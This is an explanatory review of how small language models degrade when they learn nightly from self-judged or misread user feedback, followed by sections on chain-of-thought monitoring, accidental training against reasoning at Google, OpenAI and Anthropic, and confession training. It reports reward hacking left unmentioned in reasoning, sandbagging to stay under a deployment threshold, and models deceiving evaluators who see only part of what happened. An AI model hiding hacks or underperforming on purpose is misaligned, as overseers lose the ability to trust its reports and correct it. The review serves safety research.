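A model can also learn from its past attempts by training on them every night. A bad lesson then affects the next day's attempts, which the model will also learn from. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp follows small models through this cycle for up to a year and asks whether the model or the person it works for should decide which attempts it learns from when nobody checks the results.

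### Thirty tasks a day

The models are Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, so a user's messages would never have to leave the device. Their original weights stay fixed, and everything they learn goes into an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Each day has four steps:

1. The model attempts 30 tasks with tools, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt.
2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
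3. At night, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the lessons. The training data include the 150 most recent examples.
4. The next morning, the model usually takes an exam on tasks that it never practises.

The judge is the main thing that varies:

| Judge | What it uses |
|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the simulated user chose, with no risk of misreading it |
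| The model itself | Its own steps and their result |
| The model with the user's words | The same, plus what the user said |
| Separate reader | The request and the user's reaction, but not the attempt |

The true outcome is an upper bound, since a deployed model wouldn't have it. The other judges are simplified versions of published methods, and the originals might do better.

Most of the 127 runs used WebShop, a simulated shop with 1,000 products in this setup. The model reads a request, searches, and has up to 15 steps to buy something. The exam score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match the requests. A practice attempt that scores below 50 counts as a failure.

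The models learned less about shopping than this suggests. Before training, the 0.6B model bought something on 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps on the rest. After two weeks of lessons chosen by true outcome, it bought something on 99% of tasks, in about three steps. Its purchases matched the requests no better, scoring 63 on average compared with 67 before training. It had learned to complete a purchase. The runs that later "collapsed" had stopped buying. The results may not carry over to harder skills, such as finding an error in a proof.

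### The model as its own judge

All the models started at about 13 points. After a week, the average was 62 when answers were judged by the true outcome, 55 when the model judged itself and 45 when it also received user feedback. After two weeks, the averages were 63, 27 and 23. All nine of the self-judged runs that finished scored lower than they had the week before. Models that never trained were at 14.

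More time didn't help. In five year-long runs where models judged themselves using the user's words, scores peaked at 52 around day 6, were back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. The only year-long run that used the true outcome instead ended at 61. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some of which froze earlier learning to protect it, but performance declined with all of them.

When models judged their own work, 17% to 47% of the lessons they accepted were failed attempts. This fits the earlier evidence on unaided self-correction. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* suggests that one reason is that models find it harder to recognise errors they can't correct. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revised answers in which only one had fixed a planted error. It picked the right one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error by itself, but 72.2% of the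 time when it had needed a user's comment to fix it.

The comparison with the true outcome isn't entirely fair. With the other judges, the model could retry an attempt the judge had rejected, and successful retries also produced preference pairs for DPO. The true-outcome runs had neither retries nor preference pairs. Some of the decline could come from this extra training, and Kongsilp ran no self-judged models without it.

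In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall in mathematics. They rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first it kept pace with a copy trained on the correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps. In a related test, they rewarded the model's confidence on 25 problems, one at a time. Training changed whether its main answer was correct on only three. On the rest, it became more confident in the answer it already had, right or wrong.

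Such a decline can also have causes other than a bad judge. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7B model to write programs, with rewards from an automatic grader. In one run, its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. But in WebShop, the models judged by true outcome kept their gains under the same nightly schedule, which suggests that the judge or the retries caused the decline there.

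### When a polite goodbye becomes a lesson

The separate reader is another copy of Qwen3-0.6B, trained to interpret people's reactions and then frozen so that the learning model can't change how it is judged. It scores each reaction. A score of 100 or 80 turns the attempt into a lesson, and a score of 20 or 0 rejects it. If the reaction is unclear, the model learns nothing from it.

The first version worked fairly well with a simulated user who gave one fixed kind of response to each outcome. After two weeks, four of its five runs were between 34 and 59, although none had learned from more than seven lessons, compared with at least 247 for the true-outcome runs.

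Kongsilp then made the user more realistic. When the model bought nothing, this user gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise stayed silent. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the user's replies as different personalities, including a very polite one. The reader's second version had learned from reactions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had labelled. Two of its five runs reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night.

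Each of those three had learned from between one and three polite goodbyes. In one case, a user wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader scored this 100, with a confidence of 0.92.

This version of the reader rated only how well the attempt had gone, and warm thanks contain no complaint that would lower the rating. The third version therefore first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and doesn't score thanks for the effort, sarcasm, reluctant acceptance or silence. On recorded reactions in which users gave up or complained politely, it misclassified 1.0% as success, down from 15.8%. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

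That test favours the new version, because its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafers customer's goodbye. A larger reader model might not solve the problem either. Even with the new guide, Qwen3-32B labelled about half of the sarcastic reactions and half of the politely unhappy ones as approval, though it had written them itself.

### How a few false lessons compound

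A rough calculation shows why one night can do so much damage. Suppose that the model makes a purchase on 6 of its 30 tasks, close to its rate before training, and that the user gives up on half of the other 24. The second version of the reader accepts 15.8% of the give-ups. Suppose also that it accepts a third of the purchases, and that every purchase it accepts is a good one.

A successful attempt takes about four steps and a failed one takes 15. In these runs, each step was a separate training example, so a failure carried almost four times as much weight. The second column uses the 4% purchase rate of the runs that collapsed:

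| Average per day | Before training | After a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 6 | 1.2 |
| Give-ups | 12 | 14.4 |
| True lessons | 2 | 0.4 |
| False lessons | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Failures as a share of lessons | 49% | 85% |
| Failures as a share of training examples | 78% | 96% |

The number of false lessons hardly changes. The model can't recover because it no longer makes the purchases that would give it true lessons. With the third version's error rate of 1.0%, the same model would get about one false lesson every eight days at first, leaving it time to learn to buy.

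Luck affects these averages because the runs had so few lessons. Those with a reader had at most six on the first night. Seven of the 20 runs with any version of the reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or above. Two of five runs still collapsed when each lesson counted once, however many steps it had, and training happened only after five new lessons.

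Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. A value of −1 would mean that ordering the runs from the smallest share of failures to the largest also ordered them from the best score to the worst. The number of lessons mattered less. But the correlation with failures is partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying can supply only failed attempts. It also comes mostly from differences between judges, and was weak within the self-judged runs. The first night is better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level.

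Other research suggests that training can work despite many more errors than this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified form of GRPO and finds that a model improves as long as its judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The reader in the example easily meets that condition, accepting 33% of purchases and 8% of failures. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's best test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when the false acceptance and false rejection rates both rose from 5% to 30%. Those methods compare many attempts, so random errors partly cancel out, but the nightly models copied only a handful of accepted attempts, and the reader's errors kept favouring the same bad behaviour.

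Saving and testing earlier versions could limit the damage, as with a list of rules. Kongsilp didn't try restoring an earlier adapter after a bad exam, but Lin tested something similar over ten rounds of training. Each round started from the best version of the previous round and stopped soon after the point where that version had peaked. The final success rate was 22.2%, compared with 11.8% without these measures.

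### Clean lessons that still fade

With the third version of the reader, four of five runs were between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the true-outcome runs at 63. The fifth had collapsed after learning from one give-up on the first night. Kongsilp then extended the runs to 60 days. The four good runs fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, when they were no better than self-judging. The true-outcome runs were still at 62.

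False lessons don't explain this decline, since failures made up only 2% to 10% of what the four models learned. But the models had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or more in the true-outcome runs. Kongsilp doubts that having few lessons was the only cause, because the runs with the first version had even fewer and kept their gains. But those runs lasted only 14 days, and the later runs were also doing well at day 14.

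Repetition is another possible explanation. The 150 stored examples hold about 40 to 50 lessons, so at two new lessons a day the model would train on each one for about three weeks. With the true outcome as judge, new lessons would replace the old ones every two or three days. Limiting the version with that judge to two new lessons a day would test both explanations.

### What the user could not see

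WebShop's simulated user always reacted to the real outcome. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Each model practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and the exams also covered telecom. The table shows the percentage of exam tasks completed before and after, averaged over three runs:

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) |
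|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7B, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6B, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

When the reader was the judge, 80% of the lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer replied that this was perfect and all they needed. The reader scored the reaction 100, correctly judging what the customer thought. A better reader would have made the same mistake, because a customer's reaction can't contain information the customer doesn't have.

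Lessons chosen by true outcome were correct, but about three-quarters of them came from airline tasks, where small models succeed more often, and telecom scores fell in all six runs that used them. The models may have become narrower by practising what they already did well. This result is tentative because there were so few runs and only 20 to 40 exam tasks per subject. Kongsilp also did not test models without learning on this benchmark, so the scores before training are the only baseline.

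People make the same mistake as the simulated customers. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to shop with the help of a chatbot. They rated a chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 right after deciding what to buy, but 2.65 once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. A chatbot trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards.

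Rewarding live approval could also teach a model to exploit what users can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened leads a model to make its performance look better than it was, go to excessive lengths to impress them, or both.

Reactions can still help when the user sees the effect of what the agent did. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained larger Qwen3 models on the verified outcome of each conversation, with extra credit based on how the customer responded to each turn. Compared with training on outcomes alone, this raised the 14B model's average across nine tests from 42.5% to 52.7%, and its score on τ²-bench's telecom tasks from 26.3% to 83.6%. Customers in the telecom tasks change settings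 on their own phones and can report whether a fix worked. The model did slightly worse on two of the three retail tests. The simulated customer also labelled its own reactions, so the method didn't require interpreting polite replies.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do as well as what they say. A user may give up politely without buying anything, and a returned product or a cancelled booking can reveal a failure that the user didn't notice at first. But this evidence may arrive weeks later, after the model has trained on the mistake.

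## Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning

A customer can't see what an agent did to a booking, but the company that runs the agent can usually read its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's paper on the same work, argues that for most purposes the reasoning doesn't have to explain fully how the model reached its answer, as long as a reader can tell particular things from it, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. The paper calls this quality "monitorability".

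### Penalising what a model writes

A developer who sees a model planning a shortcut in its reasoning may want to penalise the plan. Suppose a model writes four programs that all pass the tests. Two solve the problem properly and two take a shortcut, but the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut in only one case. Penalising the mention cuts that answer's reward from 1 to 0. GRPO then gives that answer an advantage of −1.73 and the other three +0.58, so the unmentioned shortcut is reinforced as much as the proper solutions. If the penalty depended on the programs instead, both shortcuts would get −1 and both proper solutions +1.

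In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by the stronger o3-mini by reading its reasoning. They also warned that training against such a monitor could teach a model to hide its intent. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a post about the paper, Mowshowitz generalizes this into the rule that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior.

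### What Google measured

Google broke this rule by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the measurements. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

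| Measure | Change during training | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking | down 61% | Their frequency at the start |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% | Their level at the start |
| Reward hacks the model didn't mention | 11.2% → 36.4% | All reward hacks at that point in training |

The first figure measures a 61% fall in how often certain terms appeared, although people often describe it as a fall in openly discussed shortcuts. As a rough calculation, suppose the model hacked 100 solutions at the start and, in line with the second row, 126 at the end. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the final 126, a fall of only about 10%. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. The model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning was still of some use as a guide to its conduct, though less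 than before.

In a comparable run without the mistake, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. Google reasonably takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't explain why hacking itself became more common. Ordinary pressure to score well might have caused that. Google also examined the run after the fact instead of designing it as an experiment, and one small run isn't enough to tell how large the effect would be in a frontier model. The effect may also vary between developers, as Cheng points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

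Google could detect the unmentioned hacks because it compared the reasoning with signs of hacking in the solutions. Someone who had only the reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement.

### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar mistakes with models they released. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the models grading its reinforcement learning had been able to read the chain of thought. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of the disclosure, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

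OpenAI found no clear damage. Graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also ran experiments in which graders put pressure on the reasoning, and various properties of the reasoning did not change, even though all but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model.

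This doesn't contradict Google's result. Google's penalty was for shortcuts, which the model often discussed, while OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning but seem to have made little use of it. The damage probably depends on how much the reasoning affects the reward.

Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised. Its remaining worry is about things models rarely write. If a model mentioned a misaligned goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the penalty would apply to 0.0015% of all attempts. That is too few for OpenAI's tests to detect, but frontier training is so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood puts the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3%. Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful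 action, but developers would have lost evidence about what the model was inclined to do.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when assessing the risk from its models. The post argues that these training mistakes still matter because misleading reasoning could make deliberate misconduct look like an accident.

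### Confessions

A developer can also ask the model what it did and reward it for telling the truth. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, a confession, after its answer. A system message asks for it, and it has three parts:

1. a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
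2. an assessment of whether the answer followed each one
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Confessing to cheating therefore doesn't reduce the reward gained by cheating. DeepSeek's proof training, by contrast, added the scores for the proof and the self-assessment into one reward.

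In one example, a user asks for a letter from a chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model decides to approximate because exact counts are hard, then writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number is right. In its confession, it reports that it wrote about the sport as asked but failed to meet the word counts.

The confession judge has no access to the truth either, so a false confession might fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that admitting a fault is usually easier than hiding it, because an admission shows the judge where to look and is therefore easy to check. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so hacking earns more reward on average. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge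 50% of the time, but the judge would accept an honest admission 90% of the time, the model gets the most reward on average by hacking and then admitting it.

This argument is weaker for confessions that report no problem. Checking a claim of full compliance can be as hard as checking the answer, and a model has less incentive to report a fault that the judge would miss.

OpenAI tested the argument by using the same weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions in tasks like the chef's letter. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly 100% of the model's failures. This is encouraging, but a wrong word count is easy to verify once someone points it out.

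Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all the model's answers, not just those where it misbehaved. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases. OpenAI says nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions, like unaided self-correction, are therefore limited by the model's ability to notice its own errors.

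### Later results on confessions

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because false confessions were already rare. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to identify the misbehaviour as a failure to follow an instruction, instead of expressing uncertainty.

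The results appeared to get worse on a test for sandbagging, in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the missing motive is the important part for a supervisor, since wrong answers alone could mean that the model lacked the ability.

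They see confessions as a complement to reading the chain of thought. Confessions work even when the model answers without writing any reasoning, so they could remain useful if future reasoning becomes hard to read. But a model may confess only to what the form covers, while a chain of thought can reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about. In many of OpenAI's tests, a monitor was less accurate when given the confession instead of the reasoning, although confessions helped in some. Many of those tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which is not the kind of wrongdoing models are meant to confess.

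Because the judge doesn't need correct labels, OpenAI could train confessions on all its usual reinforcement learning tasks, not only special safety tests. But the 2025 experiments were small, and a model confesses to misbehaviour only after it has happened.

Confession training also changes the weights the model uses for ordinary answers, which could affect its performance. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter that is switched off while the main model works. The paper also describes an earlier method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests, so some honesty training carries over to more serious matters.

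### Which methods put pressure on the reasoning

Most of the training methods that use feedback, tools, review or principles reward a result. Some also reward or imitate particular kinds of reasoning:

| Training | What it rewards or imitates | Direct pressure on the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up clicks and kept edits | What the user sees | No |
| Correct answers with a code interpreter | The final answer | No |
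| ASPO's adjustment for early code | The position of the first program | Yes |
| SCoRe | Whether each attempt is correct | No |
| DeepSeek-R1's language reward | The share of words in the intended language | Yes |
| Deliberative alignment, fine-tuning | Reasoning about the rules, and the answer | Yes |
| Deliberative alignment, reinforcement learning | The answer | No |
| Confessions | A separate report | No |

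Process supervision also belongs among the direct pressures when developers use it to train the model that writes the steps.

Rewarding the result can still change the reasoning, since it also reinforces the chain of thought behind a correct answer. Redwood Research says that the effects of rewarding outputs can spill over into the reasoning, and that models fine-tuned on earlier models' outputs may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. It suspects that both could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. But a reward based only on the result doesn't penalise a model for mentioning a shortcut. If user approval teaches a model to flatter people, for example, a supervisor may still be able to see this in its reasoning.

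The direct pressures also differ in how much they threaten supervision. DeepSeek's language reward made the reasoning easier to read and didn't depend on what the reasoning revealed. ASPO changes when a model writes code, which mainly affects how it solves the problem. Fine-tuning for deliberative alignment is riskier because a model could learn to imitate good reasoning about rules without relying on it.

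OpenAI found its accidents with an automatic system that looks for training runs in which graders can read the reasoning. Such a system can catch direct grading, but not spillover or habits inherited from an earlier model. To find those, a developer needs to use tasks where misconduct is visible in the result and measure how often the reasoning mentions it.
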